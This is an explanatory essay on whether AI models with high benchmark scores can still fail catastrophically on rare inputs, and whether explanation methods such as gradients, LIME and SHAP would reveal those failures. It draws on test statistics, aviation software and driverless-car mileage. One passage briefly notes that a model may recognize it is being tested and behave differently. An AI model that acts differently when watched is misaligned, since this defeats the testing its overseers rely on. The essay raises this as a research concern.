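# Whether AI models that pass benchmarks can still fail catastrophically on rare inputs, and whether explanations reveal it

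## What benchmark scores, edge cases and explanations are

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, which researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use to compare models. The score is usually an average, the share of inputs the model answered correctly. A model is a program that learned its task from examples rather than following written rules, so its makers can't look up what it will do with a new input and have to test it. The benchmark score is the most common summary of those tests.

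Relying on that summary raises two questions. Can a model with a very high score still fail disastrously on an input that nobody thought to test? If so, would explaining the model's decisions in advance have revealed the danger? Answering one question does not settle the other. An explanation could reveal a defect that no test input triggers, or it could look sensible until an accident happens.

### How a benchmark produces a score

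*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric that a research community has adopted to compare methods. The metric marks each output as a success or a failure and combines these marks into one number. For $n$ test inputs, with a mark $m_i$ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, accuracy is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_i$. Accuracy gives every input the same weight, however serious a mistake on it would be.

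MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87% on it, and researchers regard it as essentially solved. That score means about 13 misread digits. Those 13 might be scrawls that a person could not read either, or they might all be clear sevens with a bar through the stem, which the model gets wrong every time. The score is the same in both cases, but in the second, a bank that used the model would often misread checks from a country where people cross their sevens.

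A model could also score well by memorizing its training data. To rule this out, developers train the model on one part of their data and score it on the rest, which gives its held-out accuracy. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of the common complaints about benchmarks but still credits this split with driving the field forward. It argues that model rankings have tended to carry over from one dataset to another, even though accuracy figures do not. That is a real defense of benchmarks, but it doesn't help much with rare inputs, because the best of ten models may still misread every crossed seven.

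When researchers split one collection of data into training and test sets, both sets share its peculiarities, so several quite different models can fit both equally well (researchers call this underspecification). Language models also train on huge crawls of the web, which may include the test questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this "data contamination" and lists it as one reason why scores can overstate ability.

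*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that even a clean held-out score can be used to estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions, and it has a larger margin of error because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population. People mostly want to know generalized accuracy, but neither figure extends to questions of a different kind.

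### The assumption that use resembles testing

Using a benchmark score as a forecast assumes that a model that does well on held-out inputs will do comparably well once people use it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Raji and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Sesame Street storybook in which Grover tours a museum of "everything in the whole wide world" and opens a door labeled "Everything Else" that leads outdoors. A benchmark likewise covers a limited set of cases, and most of the inputs a model receives in deployment fall outside it. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between performance in controlled tests and in real conditions an "evaluation gap", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists predicting worst-case risks among the persistent difficulties of benchmarking and auditing.

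Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs a model is trained or tested on and the mix it receives in use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) describes two forms of it in terms of domains. A domain is a body of data with a common origin, such as one hospital, camera or region.

In a subpopulation shift, the training data includes every domain, but the proportions change when the model is used. Suppose a camera model is right on 99% of daytime pictures and 60% of night pictures, and the test set is 98% daytime. Its score is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.60, or about 98.2%. If the camera is then used for a job where half the pictures are taken at night, accuracy falls to 79.5%, even though neither kind of picture is new. An evaluator who had scored the night pictures separately could have predicted this drop, which is why Koh and colleagues usually measure performance under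 this kind of shift by the worst domain rather than the average.

In the other form, inputs come from a source, such as a hospital or a camera, that contributed nothing to the training data. The same sum then contains a term that nobody has measured. Koh and colleagues call handling such inputs "domain generalization", and they expect models to manage it only where new domains resemble the old ones. The line between the two forms is blurry, because a domain can appear in the training data but only very rarely.

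Another common division, independent of this one, is whether the relation between input and right answer changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes a covariate shift as one in which the inputs change but this relation doesn't. In other shifts, the relation itself changes. For example, a blood test result that once indicated a poor outlook may be a much weaker sign of one after a new drug arrives, and then the model gets even a familiar input wrong.

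### Edge cases, robustness and catastrophic failure

An edge case is an input that is rare or absent in the test data and that the designers did not plan for. The term is common in work on driverless cars. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball.

Engineers do not quite agree on the definition of an edge case. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) separates edge cases, in which a single condition is extreme, such as very poor visibility, from corner cases, in which ordinary conditions occur together, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking. The broader definition above covers both, but the difference matters for planning tests because twenty conditions with five settings each give 100 settings to check one at a time and about 95 trillion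 combinations.

Whether a situation counts as rare also depends on how much a system is used. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) records a usage in which "rare" describes situations that the design documents never mention but that a full fleet will meet often enough to be a problem. Something that happens once in a million miles will probably not turn up in 100,000 miles of testing, but a fleet that covers a million miles a day will meet it about daily. The newsletter essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* therefore objects to dismissing edge cases as unimportant for safety because they are unusual. Under the definition in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025), a corner case stops being one as soon as engineers add it to their data, so the set of corner cases changes as they collect more.

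Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures it for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to do things such as issue refunds. The paper divides an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its accuracy under normal ones, and caps the result at 1. The alterations include tool outages, renamed data fields and reworded requests ("end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription"). The score is still an average over alterations that the testers thought of. Bengio and colleagues set a more demanding standard, which requires safe behavior in a wide range of circumstances, including under deliberate attack.

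A catastrophic failure is one whose harm is so large that even one occurrence matters, whatever the average. Aviation rates severity and likelihood separately. A catastrophic failure condition, as the training firm Sassofia (2023) defines it, would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), an "extremely remote" failure may happen a few times in the whole operational life of all airplanes of a type, and an "extremely improbable" one should not happen at all in that time. Rabanser and colleagues report that the agency's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a billion test hours, so estimating such frequencies takes indirect methods such as importance sampling, which draws samples where the event is common and then reweights the results.

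Rabanser and colleagues apply the distinction to AI agents. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. Low, medium and high severity have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 20% of tasks, always at low severity, scores 0.95, and so does an agent that breaks one in 5% of tasks, always at high severity. The score therefore combines the frequency and severity that aviation keeps separate, and because severity is capped at 1, a bad refund and a ruined company can receive the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues do report the two components separately, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability average because, they argue, an agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the other 1%.

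### What people mean by explaining a model

Explainability is a loose term for how well people can understand why a model produced a given output. Explanation methods differ mainly in what they present as the reason.

Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Suppose a bank's model estimates the risk that a borrower will default, and gives the average applicant 20% and one applicant 70%. An additive method such as SHAP divides the 50-point difference among the entries on the form, perhaps assigning 35 points to existing debts, 20 to a short job history and minus 5 to a good salary. For images, a saliency map highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Barez and colleagues point out that such scores identify which inputs mattered but not what the model did with them.

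A concept-based explanation describes a model's decision in terms of concepts people already have, rather than raw inputs. For example, a model that inspects apples in a fruit-packing plant might first rate each apple for bruising, ripeness and mold, and then accept or reject it on those ratings alone. This design, called a concept bottleneck model, traditionally needs the list of concepts in advance, which is a problem if the concern is a defect nobody has thought of. Other methods look for concepts inside a model that has already been trained.

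Another method, training-data attribution, ranks training examples by how much they influenced an output. If a spam filter blocks a wedding invitation, for example, the top-ranked examples might be old emails containing fake invitations. Some versions estimate how the output would change if an example had counted for more or less in training.

A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, looks more like an ordinary explanation. If a traveler asks whether a train connection is feasible, the model may write down the arrival time, the walk between platforms and the departure time before answering yes. Bengio and colleagues note that these steps can improve accuracy and can indicate how the model arrived at its answer. However, the steps may not be a faithful record of that process.

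Interpretability tools examine the numbers that a model computes between input and output. The simplest, a probe, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from those numbers. A sparse autoencoder breaks the numbers into many components, called features, which researchers don't have to specify in advance. While a model translates a restaurant review, such a tool might show that a feature for sarcasm is active. A researcher can then suppress the feature and see whether the translation becomes literal. Barez and colleagues reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that includes such interventions, since finding information inside a model does not prove that the model uses it.

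### Local explanations, global explanations and bias audits

The bank's figures of 35, 20 and minus 5 form a local explanation, which describes why the model gave one output for one input, in this case one applicant. A global explanation would describe how the model treats every possible applicant, for example "high risk whenever debts exceed 40% of income, except for homeowners". The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) excludes global interpretability because local and global explanations are distinct mathematical objects. A collection of local explanations covers only the applicants in it, so it does not by itself amount to a global explanation.

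Tools for examining a model's internals are often meant to give global explanations. But according to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for tracing a language model's computation identify what produced one specific token (a word or piece of a word), so their results are also local.

A bias audit compares a system's decisions or errors across groups of people, rather than examining a single case or the mechanism. An auditor might check whether the bank refuses women more often than men with similar finances, or whether it refuses a larger share of the women who would have repaid than of the men who would have. Koh and colleagues do something similar when they score a model by its worst subpopulation. Both methods can expose a gap that the overall average hides, provided that somebody chose the relevant groups to compare.

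### Why people expect explanations to expose hidden defects

Two models can give the same answers on every test input even if one uses a sound method and the other relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the data but has no real connection to the task. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes two examples. A model that sees cows mostly on pasture and camels mostly on sand may learn to recognize the ground. In one collection of lung images, the pictures of collapsed lungs often included a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. It would score well on held-out images from the same collection but fail patients with a collapsed lung and no tube yet, who are the ones in need of a diagnosis.

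Testing would catch this only if someone thought to score untreated patients separately. An explanation might reveal it without anyone thinking of that test. If a saliency map of one ordinary, correctly classified image highlights the tube, any radiologist can see the problem and infer failures on a whole class of untested images. An explanation that gives the model's true reason can apply to inputs unlike those in the test, which a score doesn't cover.

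Barez and colleagues add that outputs alone are especially weak evidence in some situations, such as when a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. Behavioral tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. They consider examining a model's internals necessary for guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs. They also acknowledge that many studies assume that understanding a model helps make it safer, but few have tested this. Some researchers have tested a narrower version directly, for instance by planting a hospital tag in X-ray images as a false cue and checking whether explanations reveal it.

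The argument works only if the explanation is accurate, the defect shows on inputs that somebody explains, and the person looking recognizes it as a defect. The chest tube is a favorable case for the last two conditions, because it is visible in many of the images and no doctor would mistake it for part of the lung. But if a driving model's defect appears only when a disco ball is present, explanations of ordinary street scenes may not show it.

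## How much a passed test proves about rare failures

Explanations would matter less if ordinary testing alone could rule out rare failures. Arithmetic mostly determines how far a clean test result goes toward ruling them out, provided that the test inputs resemble the ones people will later send.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from the same source as the users' inputs. The model passes one test with probability $1-p$ and all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that the tester sees at least one failure is therefore

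$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model fails on one in a million inputs, a 1,000-question benchmark has a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A million questions raise the chance to about 63%, and three million raise it to 95%.

The same formula gives a limit on the failure rate after a clean test. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate $p$ at which all $n$ tests would have had only a 5% chance of passing, so $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is nearly $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit is 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

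A test with no failures sets an upper limit on the model's failure rate. If the true rate were above that limit, the model would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of getting through the test without failing. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero.

One failure in $n$ tests raises the limit to about $4.7/n$. Developers would normally fix the fault and test again, but they need fresh inputs for this, because they have just made sure that the model passes the old ones. The tests also have to be independent. A thousand questions made by rewording 100 originals ten times each may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, so the limit if the model passes them all would be nearer 3% than 0.3%.

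At a billion queries a day, a rate of one in a million still produces about 1,000 failures a day.

| Tests passed without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

### A more accurate model can be more dangerous

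The rule of three ignores how severe failures are, unless the tester decides in advance to count only severe ones. Accuracy has the same limitation. Suppose a pharmacy is choosing between two models that read handwritten prescriptions. Model A misreads 1,000 in every 100,000, always as gibberish. A pharmacist notices each error and resolves it with a phone call that costs 10 dollars. Model B misreads only 100 in every 100,000. Ninety-nine of those are also gibberish, but in the other it moves a decimal point and the patient takes ten times the right dose. If that harm is valued at 10 million dollars, Model B's errors cost about 1,000 times as much as Model A's, even though it makes a tenth as many.

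A model's expected loss is the probability of each kind of failure times its cost, added up over all kinds. Per 100,000 prescriptions, this is $10,000 for model A, which is 99% accurate, and slightly over $10 million for model B, which is 99.9% accurate.

A test on 10,000 prescriptions would very likely favor model B, since there is about a 90% chance that none of them triggers the decimal error. Even an evaluator who knew to look for overdoses could conclude little from finding none. By the rule of three, the overdose rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At 10 million dollars per overdose, that allows an expected loss of 3,000 dollars per prescription, compared with 10 cents for model A. If nobody can put a price on the worst harm, such as the collapse of a power grid, finding no failures in a test of this size puts no useful limit on the expected loss.

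### When use differs from testing

So far the test inputs have come from the same source as the inputs in use. If they don't, the limit changes by an amount that is easy to derive. Let $F$ be the set of inputs on which the model fails, $t(x)$ the probability of input $x$ in testing, and $u(x)$ its probability in use. Multiplying and dividing by $t(x)$ gives

$$\text{rate in use}=\sum_{x\in F}u(x)=\sum_{x\in F}\frac{u(x)}{t(x)}\,t(x)\;\le\; M\times\text{rate in testing},$$

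where $M$ is the largest value of $u(x)/t(x)$ for any input. This is the density ratio, and it measures how much more common an input is in use than it was in the test.

Suppose a camera model faces the shift described earlier, from 2% night pictures in testing to 50% in use. Night pictures are now 25 times as common, so $M$ is 25. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate in use is 25 × 0.3%, or 7.5%, instead of 0.3%. A direct count gives nearly the same answer. Only about 20 of the 1,000 test pictures were taken at night, and 20 tests without a failure can't exclude a failure rate of about 14% on night pictures. Since half the pictures in use are taken at night, the model could still fail on about 7% of all pictures.

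If the test set contains no pictures of snow, $t(x)$ is zero for those pictures, the ratio is infinite, and the test gives no limit on how often the model fails on them. Suppose one in 1,000 pictures the camera takes in use shows snow, and the model gets every one wrong. Its failure rate is then at least 0.1%, and passing ten million more tests on pictures without snow would not reveal this.

The formula also requires knowing $M$, which means knowing how common each kind of input will be. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, wrote that test data can support predictions only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. They added that engineers had no way to describe a program's environment that would let them calculate the program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another.

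In the extreme case, a deliberate attacker who has found an input that breaks the model can send it repeatedly, so the failure rate for that user is 100%, whatever it was in testing. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users may search for such inputs with more resources than the developer's red team, who attack the model before release.

### Models that a test cannot tell apart

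One might still hope that a model that has learned its task properly will handle snow without any tests on snow. The difficulty is that the data usually fit other models as well. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe this with a set of near-optimal predictors:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

$\mathcal{F}$ contains all the models under consideration, $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is model $f$'s average error on inputs from the data's source $p$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. If two models each get at most 0.1% of these inputs wrong, they can disagree on at most 0.2% of them, so more held-out data from the same source will hardly separate them. A task is underspecified when models whose error is within the tolerance behave differently on other inputs.

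Suppose a chemical plant trains two models on its records to decide when to shut down a reactor. In every record, the temperature and pressure were either both normal or both high, and the operators shut the reactor down when they were high. One model learns to react to temperature and the other to pressure. Both get every training and test record right. Then a pipe leaks, and the pressure drops while the reactor overheats. The first model shuts the reactor down, but the second leaves it running.

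Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) quantify this in *Predicting is not Understanding*. They take the largest group of models that have low error on both training and validation data but nearly always give different answers on out-of-distribution inputs, and measure its share of all the available models. The related Rashomon set also collects models that fit the data about equally well, but it ignores what they do on other kinds of data. Teney and colleagues conclude that accuracy on familiar data cannot identify the robust model without some further assumption. The paper cites an earlier study by D'Amour and colleagues in which trained models that differed only in their random starting point did about equally well on familiar data but very differently elsewhere.

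Underspecification can sometimes be fixed with little extra data. In the plant, one record of a hot reactor at low pressure would have ruled out the second model. Lee and colleagues use this by training several models that agree on the labeled data and disagree as much as possible on unlabeled examples from the new setting. A person then labels the examples on which the models disagree most, and in some of their experiments a single label was enough to pick the best model. They also suggest that a person could compare saliency maps to see which model relies on the right part of the image, which would need no labels from the new setting. However, the method needs a collection of inputs from that setting, such as photographs of snow, so it can't help with a leak that nobody has imagined.

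### Making rare failures common

Sometimes engineers know which conditions are dangerous, and the only trouble is that they rarely occur together. A tester can then use importance sampling in a simulation, drawing inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from a distribution $s$ that favors the dangerous conditions and estimating the failure rate in use as

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i\in F]\;\frac{u(x_i)}{s(x_i)}.$$

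The bracket is 1 if the model fails on $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. The fraction reduces each failure's weight in proportion to how much the simulation exaggerated its conditions.

Suppose a delivery robot can crash only when there is fog, the pavement is icy and its main sensor is dirty. Each condition occurs independently on 1 trip in 100, so all three occur together on one trip in a million. In the simulation, the tester gives each a probability of one half. About 125 of 1,000 simulated trips then have all three conditions. Suppose the robot crashes on 50 of those trips. Each crash gets a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^3$, or 0.000008, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.000008 / 1,000, or 0.4 crashes per million trips. A tester who simulated ordinary trips would need about 125 million of them to see 50 crashes.

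The method depends on knowing the real probabilities. If fog and ice always come together, all three conditions coincide on one trip in 10,000, and the true crash rate is a hundred times the estimate. The sampling must also cover every kind of input on which the model fails. If the robot also falls into open cellar doors, and the simulator contains no cellar doors, the estimate will omit those falls however long the simulation runs. Extreme-value methods instead estimate rare failures by extrapolating from the worst results in a test.

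In an essay, the Alignment Research Center proposes estimating a model's failure rate by analyzing its internal structure, without having to find a single failure. If a catastrophic output requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs, the estimate would be $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$. This calculation is valid only if the features are independent. The essay shows how such assumptions can fail with the example of a small network that computes a complicated yes-or-no value twice and checks whether the two copies match. They always match, but treating them as independent coin flips gives a probability of one half. In the essay's experiments, the proposed methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

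### The argument from aviation software

Software engineers faced much of this problem decades before chatbots. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Its average time to failure must then be about ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

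Littlewood and Strigini defend the requirement, though it may look absurdly strict. At a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and the system is likely to be one of many on each aircraft.

As engineers test and repair a program, its failure rate falls, and they can try to extrapolate from that trend. Butler and Finelli did this with data from a real program and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed before it met the standard. The last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Progress slows because frequent bugs show up early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini report that for a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

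Having separately written programs vote on every output may protect against rare failures much less than it would if the programs failed independently. If three programs each failed independently on one input in a million, two of them would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would imply. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Three AI models that vote on an answer would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse if they learned from similar data.

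The exception is a system that can be tested much faster than it receives inputs in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same standard. This doesn't help with flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second. But a developer can send a language model millions of test queries in parallel, which makes it feasible to test for a limit of one failure per million queries.

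Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the method for deciding whether an output is correct. If an automatic checker detects only a fraction $c$ of failures, then by the rule of three, $n$ clean tests put an upper limit of $3/(cn)$ on the failure rate. A checker that detects one failure in ten therefore raises the number of clean tests needed for a one-in-a-million limit from 3 million to 30 million. If the checker never detects some type of failure, no number of clean tests can put a limit on how often that type occurs.

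Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who thought their 1993 paper set a fixed numerical limit, because what testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. They still thought that some requirements were too strict for testers to show they had been met, and that some were becoming stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for a similar system 20 years earlier.

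### How many miles prove that a car is safe

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

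That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that their rate is lower. This would take the same fleet about 500 years. If their rate were only 5% lower, they would have to drive 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the death rate by test driving before release, and they recommended simulation, scenario tests, pilot programs and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

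Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Average American drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so a fleet with none would nearly meet the 275-million-mile standard. But those miles come from a service that was already carrying passengers, so they could not have informed the decision to launch it. The calculation also assumes that the system stayed the same throughout, while driving software changes with every update.

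Evidence about more common harms came much sooner. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles with human driving in the same places and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. That is strong evidence about injuries, but it shows little about deaths, because average drivers would have had only about half a death over 50 million miles. Even for crashes of all kinds, the result for Austin, where Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, came from a relatively small sample.

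### What can supplement a passed test

The strongest reply to the testing argument is that software developers know things about their systems, and that the rule of three doesn't account for any of it. Bridge engineers, similarly, rely on more than driving trucks across a bridge, because they know the strength of steel and that a bridge that holds 100 tons will also hold 50.

Littlewood and Strigini consider this reply and use Bayes' rule to calculate how much prior knowledge it would require. With no prior knowledge, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has a $t_0/(t_0+t)$ chance of running for another $t$ hours without failing, so it has an even chance of doubling its record. The same formula applies to queries, so a model that has handled three million queries without failing has an even chance of getting through the next three million. At a billion queries a day, those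 would take about four minutes.

In the simplest version of their formula with prior knowledge, that knowledge counts as $b$ extra hours of running without failure. The chance of running another $t$ hours without failure, after $t_0$ failure-free hours of testing, is then $(b+t_0)/(b+t_0+t)$. An engineer who has tested for 1,000 hours and wants a 50% chance of a million more needs prior knowledge equivalent to 999,000 hours, so nearly all the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

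A good track record justifies only limited confidence in a new product. If a development method has succeeded in ten out of ten projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next project succeeds is 11/12. This estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure similarity for software. Software also lacks the continuity that makes a bridge predictable. A program that handles a heavy load may still fail on an unusual combination of light ones. The same worry applies to AI models because they can depend on shortcuts.

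Developers can also build a structured argument, often called a safety case, that connects a specific claim about a system to the evidence for it. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) argues that developers should produce direct evidence that their software is dependable, rather than rely on the effectiveness of their development process. A safety case can combine test results with design analysis and operating history. It needs explicit assumptions and good evidence at every step, because one false assumption can invalidate the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that combining a good track record with a long test without failures raises confidence, but not dramatically.

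Their 2011 article adds a more promising idea, the "probability of perfection". Careful design and checking are mainly evidence that a program has no faults of some kind at all, rather than that it fails at some particular low rate. The difference matters a lot over long use. If an engineer is justifiably 90% sure that a fault is absent, the chance of never seeing it is at least 90%, even after a trillion uses, whereas confidence from testing alone shrinks as use outgrows the test. But a 10% chance of a catastrophic fault may still be far too high, and the 90% figure itself needs evidence to support it.

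Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, comes closest to ruling out rare failures. A proof can cover every input that fits its assumptions, including inputs nobody has thought of. But the property must be stated precisely. "The car never hits a pedestrian" is hard to prove partly because nobody has formally defined what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. The system's design must also make the proof manageable, and Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that verification is tractable only for systems designed with it in mind. Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs can contain errors, and that even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

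It can be easier to prove something about a simple program placed around the model. The pharmacy could pass every reading through a few lines of code that reject any dose above the maximum for that drug. Without knowing how the model works, an engineer could then prove that no larger dose gets through, whatever it outputs. The proof would not cover a tenfold overdose that still falls below the maximum, or the right dose of the wrong drug.

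## Why explaining or bias-auditing single decisions leaves other inputs unexamined

Most explanation methods describe one decision at a time, so they share much of testing's limitation: examining a limited number of inputs can miss rare failures.

### Two models with the same explanations

Suppose an engineer must choose between two models that control the gates at the base of a dam. Both take the water level, the inflow and the wind speed, and output how far to open the gates, from 0 to 100%. Their outputs are identical except when a gale blows during a drought, which happens in one reading in a million. The first model then keeps the gates shut, while the second opens them fully and floods the campsite downstream.

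The engineer asks for an explanation of a decision on a calm, wet day. A gradient-based method measures how much the output changes when one reading changes very slightly. For feature $j$ of input $x$, with $e_j$ a step of one unit in that feature, it computes

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)=\lim_{h\to 0}\frac{f(x+he_j)-f(x)}{h}.$$

The gradient at $x$ depends only on the model's outputs at $x$ and at points arbitrarily close to it. The two models give the same outputs near a calm, wet day, so their gradients there are equal. The same is true at every other input away from the region where gale and drought coincide, so the engineer could collect a billion gradient explanations from these inputs and still not know which model is which.

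Explaining randomly chosen decisions would help only if one of them fell in that region. For 1,000 decisions, the chance of that is about 0.1%, the same as for 1,000 ordinary tests. Even if the engineer found such a reading, they would see the defect from the open gates, without any explanation.

The argument applies only if the cause of the failure doesn't affect the output on the inputs chosen for explanation. It therefore doesn't cover the lung model's chest-tube shortcut, which affected the output on ordinary images, but it does cover a rule that affects the output only when there are gales in a drought.

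The argument shows that explanations that reveal no problem can't rule out a model like the second one, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. Researchers can build them on purpose, and they have tested explanation methods on classifiers with planted defects.

### LIME and the neighbors of an input

Some methods also query the model at other inputs, so they could reach the rare ones where it fails. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one such method, LIME, which explains individual predictions. As *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) summarizes it, LIME samples inputs near the one in question, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a sparse linear model to those predictions. The features with large coefficients become the explanation.

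The explanation method LIME can expose a shortcut that a test score does not reveal. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that labeled newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist with 92.4% accuracy on the test set. LIME removed words from a post and put them back, measuring how the predicted probabilities changed. This showed that the classifier relied on a quirk of the collection and would not be able to sort such documents in the real world.

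That shortcut affected ordinary posts. A classifier could instead fail only on posts that contain some rare phrase. LIME varies a post by removing words, so it won't query a failing input unless the post being explained already contains the phrase.

For numerical readings, LIME samples the region only when the reading being explained is close to it. Suppose the engineer explains a reading taken during a drought, with a wind just short of a gale. LIME draws 100 neighbors, and one of them, two standard deviations windier than the original, is in the region. The second model outputs 100% for that neighbor and 0% for the others. When LIME fits a straight line by least squares to $n$ samples, one sample $k$ standard deviations from the center and too high by $\Delta$ raises the fitted effect of wind, per standard deviation, by about $k\Delta/n$. Here that is 2 × 100 / 100, or 2 percentage points.

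The engineer would see that more wind opens the gates slightly, which sounds reasonable, and a sparse fit might drop such a small effect. Yet one of the 100 recorded predictions was to open the gates fully. Reading the raw predictions would have revealed the failure, but the fitted line hid it by averaging it with the other 99.

### SHAP and the background data

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, the additive method that split the loan applicant's 50-point difference among the entries on the form. It compares the input with a background data set, often the training data. For any subset $S$ of the features, SHAP keeps the input's own values for $S$, fills in the rest from a background example $X$, and averages the model's output over the background:

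$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[f(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})\big].$$

It then switches the features one at a time from background values to the input's values. A feature's score is the average change in $v$ when that feature is switched, over every possible order.

Filling in values this way creates combinations that nobody has observed. Suppose gales occur in one reading in 10,000 and droughts, independently, in one in 100. The background set has 100 readings, including one from a drought and none from a gale. If the engineer explains the model's output for a gale over a full reservoir, SHAP combines that wind speed with the drought reading's level and inflow, and so runs the model on a gale in a drought. If the engineer explains 1,000 readings, the chance that at least one is a gale is about 9.5%. The chance that 1,000 plain tests include a gale in a drought is about 0.1%, so SHAP is nearly a hundred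 times as likely to test that combination.

The score for wind is only a third of a percentage point higher in the second model than in the first. When only the wind speed comes from the explained reading, one of the 100 combinations opens the gates fully, which raises the average opening by 1 percentage point. This happens only in the two of six orders where wind comes first. In the other four, the full reservoir or its inflow is already in place, so the combination is no longer a drought.

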